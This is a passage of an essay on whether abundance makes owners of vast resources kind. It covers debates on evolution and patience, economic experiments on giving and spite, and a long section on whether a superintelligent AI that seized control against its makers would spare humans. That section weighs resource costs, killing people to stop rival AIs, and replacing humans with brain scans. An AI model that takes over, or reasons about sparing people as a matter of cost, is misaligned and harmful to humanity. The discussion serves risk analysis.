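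Altruism does badly on this account. Someone who builds a useful bridge helps civilisation, but if the effort reduces the long-run reproduction of whatever made her build it, bridge-building will become rarer. The only way Hanson sees to avoid this is to stop evolution or slow it drastically, which would require a strong government over the whole civilisation. He thinks this would risk slow decay, would last only until aliens arrived, and isn't worth it. In a later note, he accepts that some stable situations might reward other values as well as reproduction, but he doubts anyone could maintain them for long.

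The disagreement depends largely on whether the race ever ends. The Eudaimonians win by behaving like Locusts until there is nothing left to claim, and then using what they hold for happy lives. Nobody knows how easy galaxies are to defend. If owners can defend a galaxy with few resources, the Eudaimonians can carry out their plan in peace. If a neighbour who devotes nothing to happiness can always build a bigger fleet and take the galaxy, the competition never stops, and Hanson's prediction looks much stronger.

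There is also some reason to think that desires other than the desire to reproduce can survive harsh competition. In his keynote at the Post-AGI Workshop in December 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge traced human values to Malthusian competition, in which populations grow until the available resources limit them. If he is right, such competition has already produced kindness once, along with many other values.

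Hanson largely agrees with Christiano about patience itself. In *Long Views Are Coming*, he notes that early farmers learned to plan a year ahead and that modern organisations can plan a few years ahead. He expects competition to keep favouring those who can plan further ahead, until they dominate. He welcomes this because the future will no longer be neglected, but he thinks there may be fights over its direction.

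*Should we expect the future to be good?* argues that Christiano's case is weakest when it comes to those fights. It divides his argument into three premises and rejects all three. The second is that people who care about the distant future mostly have decent values. But religious and political fanatics also have a vision of how the world should be, and they will work for generations to bring it about.

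The critique illustrates the danger with a model in which a group's share of the population rises whenever it spreads faster than average. If patient altruists start at 1% and spread 50% faster than people who care only about the short term, they reach 60% in ten years. But if there are also fanatics, who start at 0.2% and spread 80% faster than the short-term group, the altruists peak at just over 20% and fall to about 5% by year 15, when the fanatics make up around 94%.

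These growth rates are invented, and the fastest-growing group is bound to win in a model like this. According to the critique, no fanatical group is likely to keep such a lead forever, but it is equally implausible that altruists would always outpace every fanatical group. Fanatical movements have tended to spread quickly in times of fear and instability, and they are more willing than altruists to seize power by force. Altruists, however, may reason better and cooperate more easily.

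The critique also disputes the premise that those who care most about the future will have the most influence over it. A person who takes the next million years seriously has strong reasons to hesitate, because she may be wrong about the consequences of her actions and even about her own values. Someone who wants to be rich by next year won't hesitate for those reasons, and can still change institutions in ways that last for centuries.

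Finally, altruists could gain complete control and still fail. They might build AI successors that don't share their values, or pass on their values and later discover that they no longer agree with them. The critique concludes that there is no principled way to put a precise probability on the future being good. Even this modest conclusion undermines Christiano's confidence, since he had called the triumph of the patient one of the most solid features of an uncertain future.

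## Would an AI that cared very little about humans spare them?

The hardest test for the cheap altruism argument is an owner who hardly cares about others at all. Writers on AI safety have argued for years about one such owner, a superintelligent AI that seizes control of the world against its makers' intentions and has little or no concern for the people in it. In one respect the test is easy, because the AI only has to leave one planet alone, not fill galaxies with happy people.

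### What Earth's sunlight is worth

An AI that wanted as much energy as possible might surround the Sun with solar collectors, which would leave Earth dark and frozen. To spare Earth, it would have to leave a gap. Earth has a radius of about 6,400 km and orbits about 150 million km from the Sun, so the fraction of sunlight that reaches it is

πR² / 4πd² = 6,400² / (4 × 150,000,000²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

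or 4.5 parts in 10 billion. Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, turns this into money. If Bernard Arnault has $170 billion, the same share of his fortune is $77.18.

The gap would have to follow Earth around its orbit. A rigid shell with a permanent slot for the whole orbit would lose at least 4 parts in 100,000 of the sunlight, which is about $7 million on Arnault's scale. A swarm of separate collectors could bring the loss much closer to $77 by moving aside as Earth passed. Keeping only the people alive would take even less. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion bodies need 800 billion watts, which is about a thirtieth of a cent on the same scale.

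### A low price and a willing payer

Yudkowsky uses Arnault to argue that being able to spare money easily isn't a reason to spend it. Arnault can spend $77, but however rich he is, he won't spend it on a goal he doesn't have. Likewise, an AI with no concern for humans would close the gap in its solar collectors that lets sunlight reach Earth, because doing so would help it slightly with its other goals.

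*But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives two more reasons why a wholly indifferent AI would kill everyone. The AI can take the energy stored in living things as well as the energy in the Sun. People who have built one superintelligence might also build another, which could be a serious rival.

Humans probably couldn't buy the sunlight either. If an AI can make more out of Earth's sunlight than humans can, it gains more by taking the light than by trading for what humans make with it. The economic principle of comparative advantage shows that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, but it assumes that both countries go on existing. Yudkowsky's counterexample is horses, which could still pull carts after cars arrived but didn't always earn enough to pay for their hay.

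Paul Christiano replied to Soares with a guess that killing everyone would gain the AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. For humanity today, a trillionth is about $100 a year, and people would spend far more than that on the environment, or on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He argued that even a tiny preference about humans, in either direction, would therefore matter more to the AI than the resources. Soares replied that his essay covers only an AI that doesn't care at all. He thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something like humans.

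The two sides therefore agree about more than the tone of their exchange suggests. Both accept that humans die if the AI gives them a weight of exactly zero, and that they probably live if it gives them enough weight and has secured its power. They also agree that sparing humans would take few of the AI's resources. The same distinction between being able to help and wanting to help applies to human owners. Premise 2 of the cheap altruism argument is only that they could afford to help, so the argument also needs premise 3, that some of them would want to.

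### Whether the weight is above zero

Yudkowsky adds that even someone who spent money at random would be unlikely to help. If Arnault spent $77 at a time on random things, he would run out of money after about 2.2 billion purchases, and there are far more than 2.2 billion things to buy.

But humans would stand out from the other items on the list, because they would have built the AI and would feature in most of what it learned from. Christiano thinks there are many ways an AI could come to care a little, positively or negatively, about the civilisation that created it.

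He also argues that a mind with many loosely related preferences has many chances to have a kind one. Suppose an AI has a trillion equally strong preferences, each with a one in a trillion chance of being kind. If they are independent, the probability that at least one is kind is 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. If training produces them in a thousand batches, and the preferences in each batch are either all kind or all unkind, the probability falls to one in a billion. Nobody knows which model is closer to the truth, or whether one in a trillion is a sensible starting figure.

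The best evidence for a positive weight is that humans have one. Yudkowsky attributes human kindness to a series of accidents. For example, our ancestors had to trade favours, couldn't keep exact track of who was related to whom, and understood other people by imagining themselves in their place. He sees almost no chance that training an AI would have the same result. Christiano replies that a long list of separate causes makes kindness look less like a fluke, and that training could supply other causes, since AIs learn from human writing and their makers reward them for seeming kind. That is a fair reply to the claim that kindness is extremely rare, but an AI could learn to seem kind without being kind.

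Soares is more pessimistic about whether a faint concern for humans would last. He thinks getting an AI to care even a tiny bit, and to keep caring after it has become extremely capable and reflected on its values, is almost as hard as getting it to share human values fully.

An AI that didn't care about humans might still spare them if someone else rewarded it for doing so. Aliens it met later might want humans alive and offer something in return. Christiano suggests that humans who survived elsewhere could simulate AIs that wrongly believe they have taken over, and reward the ones that behave kindly. An AI that couldn't rule out being in such a simulation would have a selfish reason to spare people. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, considers both such rewards and the AI's own preferences, and gives about an 85%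 chance that the AI would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive.

One reader of the notes puts the chance that the AI would spare humans at no more than 10–15%. He gives 1% to the AI's own preferences, because he thinks anyone who could instil real care for humans could also have prevented the takeover. He gives another 1% to payments from humans elsewhere, because he expects such humans to be too rare to have much to bargain with. He gives 5–10% to aliens.

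This part of the dispute is least relevant to human owners, because many people already care a little about strangers. But Soares's doubt about reflection could also apply to them if they had thousands of years to revise their values.

### Humans, or something like them

Even if an AI cared a little about humans, Soares doubts that it would care about them as they are. He compares it to people who want to preserve nature but also to end the suffering of wild animals, or to rearrange nature to suit their taste. An AI that treated humanity the same way might end up with a facsimile of it. He told Christiano that he might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of all the fish in the world, but not if the same $5 could turn them into wiser creatures that understood friendship.

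Christiano answers that ordinary kindness doesn't work this way. If the creatures we are trying to help hate our plan, we try another, and we don't need a deep theory of their interests to notice that they would rather not die. Soares is more worried that people would regret what they wished for. If an AI gave people great power before they had the wisdom to use it, they might approve of every step and still end up with a future they would never have chosen. But the exchange made him somewhat more inclined to think that an AI might warp existing humans instead of killing them.

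Christiano seems right about the extreme case, since an AI that cares at all about what people want will quickly learn that they want to live. But an AI could be fond of humans without caring what they want, just as someone can love horses and still breed them into new shapes. Soares notes that the horse population fell dramatically after the invention of the car, and that the horses we still have are around because some people enjoy having them.

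Even if preserving Earth took only a tiny share of an AI's resources, the AI might choose a substitute that took less. Greenblatt thinks that preserving Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the AI's resources, and that scanning people's brains and running them as software might take more like a trillionth. If preserving Earth took exactly a billionth, an AI willing to give up at most one part in 100 billion would scan everyone and let the oceans boil. Greenblatt counts being scanned as death for anyone who wouldn't accept it on reflection. Human owners would be tempted to do the same if their own idea of helping took fewer resources than the help people actually want.

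### When other faint wishes are stronger

An AI that is a trillionth part kind to humans could also be a trillionth part cruel to them. One critic raised this with Christiano, adding that for selfish reasons the critic might prefer an AI that killed everyone to one that acted on a jumble of faint desires about humans. Christiano replied that he was discussing only kindness, and that an AI would have much less reason to develop spite in training than humans had during evolution.

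People can also care about weaker creatures, and act on that care, yet still treat them terribly because of a stronger desire that isn't itself cruel. Christiano thinks that humanity would devote much more than a millionth of its resources to the preferences of weaker creatures. Another critic points out that people spend far more than that on meat, cheese and eggs, so an animal that knew only Christiano's figure would badly misjudge how people would treat it.

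### What a month is worth

The AI would lose more from delay than from the sunlight it left for Earth. To keep the planet habitable, it would have to industrialise slowly enough that waste heat didn't ruin the climate. Christiano guesses that the delay would be closer to a month than a year, and Greenblatt thinks it would probably be less than a month. By Ord's figures, waiting a month loses a quarter of a galaxy, or about one part in 80 billion of the galaxies the AI could reach. That fraction is within Christiano's range.

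However, Greenblatt's sceptical reader imagined an AI that loses one point for each person it kills and gains 1,000 points for each star it uses. The reader assumed that this AI would slow its expansion to avoid killing eight billion people, which would lose it 8 billion points. But by delaying for a month it would lose a quarter of a galaxy, which has more than 12 billion stars. That is about 12.5 trillion points, roughly 1,600 times as many as it would lose by killing everyone, so it would wait for less than half an hour to spare them.

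In this case abundance makes kindness harder to afford. Let v be the value the AI places on humans surviving, T the value of everything else it could achieve, and ε the share of T that it loses by sparing them. If its other wants are linear, it spares humans only when

v > εT.

Leaving a gap for Earth takes a fixed amount of energy, so as the total T grows, the share lost, ε, shrinks and the loss εT stays the same. A delay loses roughly the same share of any total, so the loss grows with T, and if the universe were twice as large, v would have to be twice as large for the AI to spare humans. If the AI's utility from its other goals is logarithmic in resources, losing a share ε lowers that utility by only about ε however large the total is, and a very small v is enough.

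Impatience can make sparing humans a much bigger sacrifice. Someone who discounts the future by 2.8% a year, the rate that follows from Hanson's point about parents and children, would count a month's delay as a loss of about 0.23% of everything. That is nearly 200 million times the share of galaxies lost to the delay. Greenblatt notes that an impatient AI would also have less reason to take over and more reason to accept a deal with humans.

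Rivals can have the same effect. If two equally powerful AIs each double in size every month, one that waits a month falls from half of the total to a third. A competitor could lose nearly everything by waiting even a few days, though society as a whole would lose almost nothing. Christiano thinks this kind of conflict is the most likely reason humanity would die after an AI takeover.

How much an AI could lose to human resistance depends on whether it has already won. Christiano argues that even a moderately advanced civilisation could make itself almost perfectly safe from humans using much less than a trillionth of its resources. Another commenter on Soares's essay reckons that several AI police officers for every human wouldn't take many resources compared with keeping the humans alive. But an AI still fighting for control has much more to lose. If killing everyone raised its chance of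 winning by a tenth of a percentage point, that increase would be worth about 80 million times as much to it as avoiding a month's delay.

The same is true of human owners. The cheap altruism argument starts with people who already have their fortunes, but a faint kindness is least likely to restrain them while they are still competing for those fortunes. Even afterwards, they may never get around to acting on it. Greenblatt observes that people and organisations are very bad at pursuing tiny priorities that would take few resources and are unrelated to their other work, because somebody has to remember and arrange them. He thinks an AI in charge of a vast industrial expansion might do better.

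### The odds

Greenblatt estimates that if misaligned AIs took over, about half of the people now alive would die in expectation, and the chance of human extinction would be about 25%. He attributes 15 percentage points of the extinction risk to industrial expansion, about 5 to the takeover itself, and 4 to AIs that actively want people dead or changed beyond recognition. Christiano estimated a 50% chance of billions of deaths.

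Yudkowsky and Soares haven't changed their views nearly as much. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, from the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), discusses several ways people might survive, but maintains that an AI would be overwhelmingly more likely to consume Earth for its resources. It adds that the book's title isn't meant to express complete certainty.

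Most of this gap comes from the estimated chance of a small motive. Greenblatt puts it at 85% and multiplies it by an 80% chance that a small motive is enough, which gives about 70%. Replacing his 85% with his reader's 10–15% gives about 10%.

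## What experiments show about cheap help and cheap harm

Nobody can yet test whether a superintelligent AI would care about humans, but it is much easier to test whether humans care about strangers. Economists have done so since the 1980s, usually with the *dictator game*. An experimenter gives one person, the dictator, a sum of money, and the dictator decides how much of it to give to an anonymous stranger, who has no say. Someone who cared only about money would give nothing. Engel's 2011 survey of these games found that only 36% of dictators do that and that the average gift is 28.3% of the sum, as reported in *Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers* (Larney, Rotella and Barclay, 2019).

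This supports premise 3, which requires only that most owners care a little. It is weaker evidence about what happens when giving becomes cheap. Help can be cheap because each dollar does a great deal of good, or because the giver is so rich that she hardly misses the dollar. Both might be true for a future owner. Experimenters can easily change the price of helping, but they can't make anybody rich, so they study the effect of wealth by handing out somewhat larger sums.

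### Changing the price of a gift

Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, asked 176 economics students to divide tokens with a student they didn't know. A token was often worth more to one of the two than to the other. In one decision, the student had 40 tokens, each worth 30 cents to her if she kept it and 10 cents to the stranger if she passed it on, so giving the stranger a dollar cost her $3. In another decision the values were reversed, and giving the stranger a dollar cost her only 33 cents. Each student made 8 or 11 such decisions, and the experimenters paid out one of them at random.

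GARP, the "generalized axiom of revealed preference", tests whether a person's choices are consistent. Roughly, if her choices show that she likes A at least as much as B, she shouldn't choose B when A costs less. If her choices pass, some well-behaved utility function could have produced them. Only 18 of the 176 students failed any of the consistency tests, and only three failed badly. With eight decisions, 78% of simulated students who chose at random failed. So it seems reasonable to describe a giver by a utility function, as the three allocation cases do, at least for small sums and a single stranger.

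The students' utility functions weren't much alike. Andreoni and Miller sorted them by the simple rule that came closest to their choices:

- 47% were selfish and kept the money.
- 30% equalised, which means that they tried to leave both people with the same amount.
- 22% were efficiency-seeking and sent each token to whoever would get more for it.

Only 43% of the students followed one of these rules exactly, including 40 who never gave anything.

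An equaliser is like the woman in Case 2 in that the share she gives doesn't depend on how much money she has. But in Case 2 a fall in the price of help leaves her spending unchanged, and an equaliser spends *less*. With 40 tokens she passes 30 when they are worth more to her and only 10 when they are worth more to the stranger, because the stranger catches up with her sooner. (She would still be a remarkable owner. An equaliser who felt the same way about eight billion strangers would keep almost nothing.)

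An efficiency-seeker has the linear altruism of Case 1, but she also values her own money linearly, so getting richer doesn't change whether she gives. She gives everything when a dollar of help costs her less than a dollar, and nothing when it costs more.

The most interesting students for the cheap altruism argument are the 43 who were nearly but not quite selfish. Andreoni and Miller fitted a formula to each of the three inexact groups, and it is possible to work out from these how much of their money the students would give up at different prices:

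| Group | $4 to give $1 | $1 to give $1 | 25 cents to give $1 | 1 cent to give $1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly selfish | 0.5% | 5% | 32% | 99% |
| Nearly equalising | 47% | 38% | 30% | 16% |
| Nearly efficiency-seeking | 2% | 28% | 87% | 99.98% |

The first group looks selfish at ordinary prices. When help is four times cheaper, they give away a third of their money, and if the formula still held when a dollar of help cost one cent, they would give away nearly all of it. That is about as close as an experiment has come to the argument's central idea, although the last column goes far beyond the prices the students faced, which ranged from 25 cents to $4.

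The formulas can't predict how a fortune would change these people's giving. In the family of functions that Andreoni and Miller used, the share given depends on the price of giving but not on the size of the budget, so using them means assuming an answer to the question that separates the three allocation cases, which is whether the share changes as the budget grows.

The raw averages show the same response to price. The 176 students passed 20% of their tokens when giving a dollar cost them $3, and 32% when it cost 33 cents. Among the 34 students who also faced the most extreme prices, the figure rose from 8.5% at $4 to 37% at 25 cents. In *Giving according to GARP*, a review of the experiment and its influence, Eckel (2021) describes giving as responding to price and budget much as shopping does.

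### Matching real donations

Real donors responded to price much less than the students did. In *Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving?*, Karlan and List (2007) worked with an American civil liberties charity that wrote to 50,083 past donors in August 2005. A third received an ordinary letter. The others read that a fellow member would add $1, $2 or $3 to each dollar they gave, so each dollar the charity received would cost the donor 50, 33 or 25 cents.

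The offer of a match raised donations from 81 cents per letter to 97 cents, or by 19%. More generous matches didn't raise them further. Donors gave 94 cents per letter with a one-to-one match, $1.03 with two-to-one and 94 cents again with three-to-one, and those differences are small enough to be chance. (About 98% of the letters brought in nothing, with or without a match.)

A Case 2 altruist would behave like this once she knew about the match, and so would someone who gives only for the warm glow. Karlan and List also mention that donors may see the match as a marketing trick and assume that the charity will get the other member's money regardless. In that case, they didn't believe that the match had changed the price of giving.

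Donors everywhere got the same offers, but the match raised donations by 55% in states that had voted for George W. Bush in 2004 and had little effect in the others. Something besides price must have affected giving.

The charity still received far more with the three-to-one match: $3.75 per letter, counting the matching member's money, instead of 81 cents. If technology cut the price of help to a quarter, an owner who behaved like these donors would spend no more on strangers, but the strangers would get four times as much help.

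Karlan and List connect their result with a line of surveys in which people seem to ignore how much good they would be buying. In one by Kahneman and Knetsch, people valued famine relief in Ethiopia about as highly as famine relief in the whole of Africa. The survey involved no real money, and economists still argue about how to interpret such answers. If people really do ignore scale in this way, that is evidence against linear altruism, and they are unlikely to care about the difference between one galaxy and a thousand.

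### Raising the stakes

Larney and colleagues combined experiments from 21 papers, with 3,233 participants in total, in which researchers varied the amount of money on offer and paid it out for real. In dictator games, people gave a slightly smaller share when more was at stake. The difference was 0.145 standard deviations (a measure of how much gifts vary from person to person), and 0.2 is conventionally considered a small effect.

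Most of these experiments changed the stakes only modestly. The median "high" stake was $20, and high stakes were typically 4.5 times the low ones. The effect seemed to grow with the gap between them. The line Larney and colleagues fitted to their 18 dictator-game results implies a drop of 0.44 standard deviations when the stakes rise a hundredfold.

To convert that into dollars, suppose the standard deviation is 20 percentage points. A hundredfold rise in the stakes would then cut the average share given from about 28% to 19%, but the stranger would still get nearly 70 times as much money.

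Under Case 1, the share should rise once the giver is rich enough, but it didn't. Under Case 3, it should fall to a tenth of what it was, or under 3%, which is a much steeper fall than the fitted line shows. These dictators' behaviour was between Case 2 and Case 3, and closer to Case 2. If owners of galaxies behaved the same way, strangers would receive an enormous amount, but it would be a modest or shrinking share of the whole.

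However, the line is too uncertain to rely on heavily. With only 18 results, the link between the gap in stakes and the drop in giving is statistically borderline. Extending the line to a billionfold increase implies a drop of more than two standard deviations, which on the same assumption would put the average gift below zero.

### Choosing not to know

People can also avoid spending money to help others by not finding out that anyone needs help. In *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) gave dictators two options. Option A paid the dictator $6 and the stranger $1, and option B paid them $5 each. Of the dictators, 74% chose B, giving up $1 so that the stranger would gain $4.

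Other dictators saw only their own payments, $6 for A and $5 for B. A coin toss had decided whether the stranger's payments were as before or reversed, which made A better for both of them. The dictator could find out for free by clicking a button, but about half didn't. When the stranger's interests did conflict with the dictator's, the share who chose the generous option fell to 37%.

Of those who clicked and discovered a conflict, 75% chose B, which made them as generous as the dictators who had known all along. Everyone who faced a conflict without clicking took the $6, so the whole drop in generosity came from people who didn't look.

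Perhaps they were only in a hurry, since clicking took a moment and leaving the screen alone took no time. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, removed this difference by having dictators open one of two folders, one that revealed the stranger's payments and one that didn't. They also arranged the payments so that not even the experimenters could tell who had done what. The experiment had only 54 students, half of them dictators, but the result was much the same. With full information, 78% of dictators were generous. When they could choose ignorance, 53% chose it, and generosity in the conflict case fell to 22%.

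The effect has held up in later work, though it is smaller on average. *Ignorance by choice*, by Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, analysed 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people in experiments of this type. It found that 40% of participants avoided information they could easily have had, and that this reduced altruistic choices by 15.6 percentage points.

This is a problem for the cheap altruism argument because helping cost little and the information was easy to get. An owner of galaxies would have millions of years to learn what is good for others and whether her own projects hurt them, but she would have to want to know. Someone can care enough to give up a dollar for a victim she knows about and still prefer not to check whether there is a victim, much as people who buy factory-farmed meat can avoid learning how the animals lived.

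*Exploiting moral wiggle room* concludes that many people are fair mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, either to others or to themselves. If they mostly fear other people's opinion, an owner who answers to nobody may stop being fair. Forethought similarly argues that present agreement about morality in general may not last, because people today have practical reasons to act and talk like those around them. Unusual views attract disapproval and make it harder to trade and cooperate.

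There is some evidence that people give partly because they fear others' opinion. In two 1996 experiments that hid each dictator's choice from both the experimenters and the stranger, the average gift was 9.2% (Hoffman, McCabe and Smith) and 15% (Eckel and Grossman), compared with the 23% that Andreoni and Miller found when giving a dollar cost a dollar. But Larson and Capra hid the choices just as carefully, and more than three-quarters of their dictators were generous when they knew how their choice would affect the other person. Privacy seems to weaken generosity without removing it. For a solitary owner, the greater danger may be that she never has to find out how her choices affect others.

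### Paying to hurt

Experiments on harm have to rule out ordinary motives, such as gain and self-defence. Andreoni and Miller did this with 34 of their students. They fixed how many tokens each student and a stranger would receive, and let the student choose what a token was worth to both of them, from nothing to 10 cents. A student who cared about money, the stranger or the total would always choose 10 cents. A student who chose less gave up some of her own money to reduce the stranger's.

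Here the first column gives what the two of them would get at 10 cents a token:

| Student's and stranger's money | Own money lost per $1 destroyed | Students who destroyed some | Average share destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $13 and $1 | $13 | 1 of 34 | 0.6% |
| $11 and $2 | $5.50 | 3 of 34 | 2.4% |
| $5 and $5 | $1 | 2 of 34 | 2.9% |
| $2 and $11 | 18 cents | 8 of 34 | 9.7% |
| $1 and $13 | 8 cents | 7 of 34 | 10.3% |

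Eight students, or 23%, produced the result that Andreoni and Miller describe. Those who destroyed money usually destroyed only some of what they could. In the last row, the seven students gave up 50 cents each on average to take $6.50 from a stranger. Only one student in the experiment reduced a token's value to zero.

Andreoni and Miller read this as jealousy, because most of the destruction happened when the stranger was ahead. But the stranger was furthest ahead when destruction was cheapest, so the students may have been responding to the price. If people destroy out of jealousy, an owner of galaxies has little reason to hurt anyone except another owner, because she is ahead of everybody else. If they destroy because it is cheap, she could afford to do it on a vast scale. Letting a student with $13 destroy a poorer stranger's money for a few cents would settle the matter, but this experiment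 didn't include that case.

People can also pay to harm someone in the *ultimatum game*. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the responder accepts or rejects the split. If she rejects it, neither gets anything. Larney and colleagues note that responders tend to reject offers below 20–30% of the sum. A responder who turns down 20% gives up 25 cents for each dollar she denies the proposer, which is also the lowest price of helping in Andreoni and Miller's experiment.

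Rejections become rarer as the stakes grow. *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games*, which reports an experiment by Andersen and colleagues in northeast India, was the first paper to find rejection rates approaching zero. The stakes ranged from 20 to 20,000 rupees (about $0.41 to $410). Rejecting a 20% offer meant losing 4 rupees at the lowest stakes and 4,000 rupees, or about 40 days' wages, at the highest.

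If this result bears on abundance at all, I think it suggests that abundance makes people more vindictive. The responders with high stakes were people of ordinary means who would have had to sacrifice a large sum to reject an offer. An owner with a vast surplus is like the responder who stands to lose 4 rupees, and that responder was more willing to reject.

Most rejections are also a reply to an insulting offer, so they are evidence about punishment more than spite. Punishment may explain why some players in Ochs and Roth's 1989 bargaining experiments turned down a proposal and then suggested a split that would leave both sides with less.

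Other researchers tried to remove such excuses. In 2001 Zizzo and Oswald let people pay to destroy other players' winnings, and most did. Abbink and Sadrieh in 2009, and Abbink and Herrmann in 2011, found that people would destroy a partner's money with nothing to gain, and that they did so more often when the partner might blame the loss on bad luck. In 2008 Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter reported on a game they ran in 16 cities, in which players could pay to punish members of their group. In some cities, players often punished people who had contributed *more* to the common fund than they had. So the 23% from a single classroom of economics students is not a fixed rate for all people.

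There is one more reassuring result. In some versions of the dictator game the money starts out with the stranger, and the dictator decides how much to take. The final split could be identical to one in the ordinary game, but taking feels more like harm. Flage (2024), in *Taking games*, combined 39 experiments with 7,262 decisions and found that dictators were more generous when they had to take than when they had to give. Larger stakes may not wear this reluctance down, either. Larney and colleagues include an experiment by Leibbrandt and others in Bangladesh that raised the stakes from about a day's wages to a hundred days'. Dictators who were giving became much less generous, while dictators who were taking hardly changed. (Each version had only about 45 participants.)

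### How help and harm compare

Andreoni and Miller's 34 students had the chance both to help and to hurt a stranger, which allows an unusually direct comparison. When giving the stranger a dollar cost 25 cents, the students gave up 37% of their own money on average, or $1.48 out of $4, and the stranger gained $5.92. When taking a dollar from the stranger cost 8 cents, they gave up 10%, or about 10 cents out of $1, and the stranger lost $1.34. They spent a much larger share of their money on help, even though harm cost about a third as much.

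Helpers were also more common. About 77% of all the students gave something away in at least one decision, while 23% of the 34 destroyed something. This fits West's impression that far more people will pay extra to be kind than to be cruel, although a minority of the students would pay a little to leave a stranger worse off.

Lower prices had a similar effect on help and harm. As the price of help fell from $4 to 25 cents, the share of money that the students gave up rose about fourfold, from 8.5% to 37%. As the price of harm fell from $5.50 to 18 cents, the share also rose about fourfold, from 2.4% to 9.7%. Part of the rise in harm may be due to jealousy, for the reason given above. Still, these results don't suggest that falling prices increase help proportionally more than harm. If both respond equally to price, harm would stay at about a quarter of help however cheap the two became.

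Such a ratio can't be applied directly to the future, because it measures money, not suffering. The worst thing a student could do was keep a stranger from getting $13. Someone who would give up a dollar of her own to do that might be horrified at the idea of causing pain. Ignorance was more common than destruction in these experiments, and it could do more damage than spite or jealousy without anyone wanting it to.

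### From a few dollars to a few galaxies

By Ord's figures, the starlight of the reachable universe is about 2 × 10⁴³ times the power an average person uses today. That is about 43 tenfold increases in wealth, while the dictator experiment with the widest range covered two.

Even those two increases were in a windfall rather than in wealth. Andreoni and Miller point out that their payments measure a *change* in what a person consumes, not everything she consumes. A student given $10 also has a bank account, a future salary and rent to pay. Another dollar is worth almost exactly as much to her whether the experimenter has given her $6 or $10, so the experiment doesn't test what she would do once her personal wants begin to run out, which is what the cheap altruism argument is about.

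A laboratory experiment therefore could not detect the linear altruist of Case 1, who keeps her first 250 billion units. Any of the 40 students who never gave a cent might give away nearly all of a large enough fortune. Likewise, a student who passed up every chance to destroy a stranger's money might have a weak linear taste for harm that he or she would act on only with a fortune.

Forethought roughly estimates that billionaires give away about 6% of what their investments earn. That giving comes from their own wealth rather than a windfall, but the estimate doesn't control the price of giving as an experiment would.

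An experimenter can't give anyone a galaxy, but with a sponsor, she could offer people the chance to give up one cent so that a stranger receives $10,000. That would make helping a million times cheaper than a dollar-for-dollar gift, and 250,000 times cheaper than anything Andreoni and Miller offered. If some people still kept the cent, their altruism would be either absent or less than a millionth as strong as their self-interest. The matching test for spite would let people give up a cent so that a stranger loses $10,000, but an ethics committee would be very unlikely to approve it.

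## Deliberate harm: spite, punishment and threats

The formulas for how an owner divides her budget can include a wish to hurt people as easily as a wish to help them. Suppose the linear altruist of Case 1 is also spiteful. The weight she puts on others, a, is still a millionth, and she spends an amount h on harm.

If her spite is also linear, with weight b, her utility is √x + ag + bh. As long as b is smaller than a, she spends nothing on harm. If b is 0.0000011, slightly larger than a, she spends the first 207 billion or so units on herself and everything beyond that on hurting people. She spends nothing on helping, although her wish to help is 91% as strong as her wish to harm.

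Spite with diminishing returns takes far less. Suppose it adds s√h to her score instead of bh. Once she is rich enough to help anyone, she stops spending on harm when its marginal utility, s/(2√h), has fallen to a, at

h = (s/2a)².

If s = 0.001, she spends 250,000 units on harm whether she owns 10¹² units or 10¹⁵, even though the first unit she spends on harm satisfies her a thousand times as much as the first she spends on help. With the larger fortune, she spends about four billion times as much on helping people as on hurting them.

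She looks much worse when she is poorer. She helps nobody until she has about 250 billion units, and for every million units she spends on herself, she spends one on harm. With a billion units, she spends 1,000 on harm and nothing on help. Her acquaintances could reasonably conclude that she had no kindness.

Any linear desire with the same weight as her altruism, such as a desire for monuments, would also hold the harm at 250,000 units, because it would give her something better to do with the next unit. Without a linear desire, the harm would grow with her fortune and reach a billion units if she had 10¹⁵. If her altruism instead had square-root returns and ten times the weight of her spite, she would spend one unit on harm for every hundred on help, however rich she became.

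The formula assumes that her altruism doesn't extend to her victims. If it did, and each unit of harm cancelled the good done by 99 units of help, she would stop at 25 units instead of 250,000. But people who hate a particular group are rarely altruistic toward it.

### What a small share can do

If one unit is the power an average person uses today, 250,000 units could keep 250,000 people alive and in pain for as long as the owner had stars for fuel.

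A fixed share of a vast budget would be far worse. By Ord's figures, a trillionth of the starlight in the reachable universe would support about 2 × 10³¹ people at today's rate of energy use, more than 10²¹ times the present population. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that fanatical regimes can do only limited damage now because they rule a small part of humanity. Fanatics who held 1% of the reachable universe would have about 200 million galaxies and could cause suffering on an astronomical scale.

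So even if owners spent a hundred times as much on helping as on hurting, the harm could be enormous. On moral views that give suffering extra weight, it could outweigh the help.

### How rare is the wish to harm?

MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that people sometimes treat benefiting others as an end in itself but rarely treat harming them that way. Consistent with this, far more of the students who could pay to help or hurt a stranger chose to help.

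Persson and Savulescu, in *On the prospects of longtermism*, grant MacAskill the claim about motives but reject his optimism, because harming people is easier than benefiting them. They are mainly concerned with accidents and side effects, but the point matters for deliberate harm too. If a new technology made harm ten times cheaper and left the price of help unchanged, the owner in the square-root example would spend ten times as much on harm and do a hundred times as much damage. If it made both ten times cheaper, she would do as much damage as before for a tenth of the money. Abundance that comes from better technology is therefore safer if the technology is at least as useful for helping people as for harming them.

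MacAskill's claim is also about people in general, and owners may not be typical. If a few owners end up with everything, the rarity of cruelty makes a cruel owner unlikely but doesn't limit the damage one could do.

Deaths from past atrocities were concentrated in this way. The fanaticism essay counts 116 events since 1800 that each killed more than 100,000 people, and the ten deadliest account for 68% of the deaths. A study of only typical atrocities would therefore leave out most of the deaths.

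### Cruel people and power

Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, argue that cruel people are more likely than others to reach the top. They focus on four traits that psychologists call the *Dark Tetrad*:

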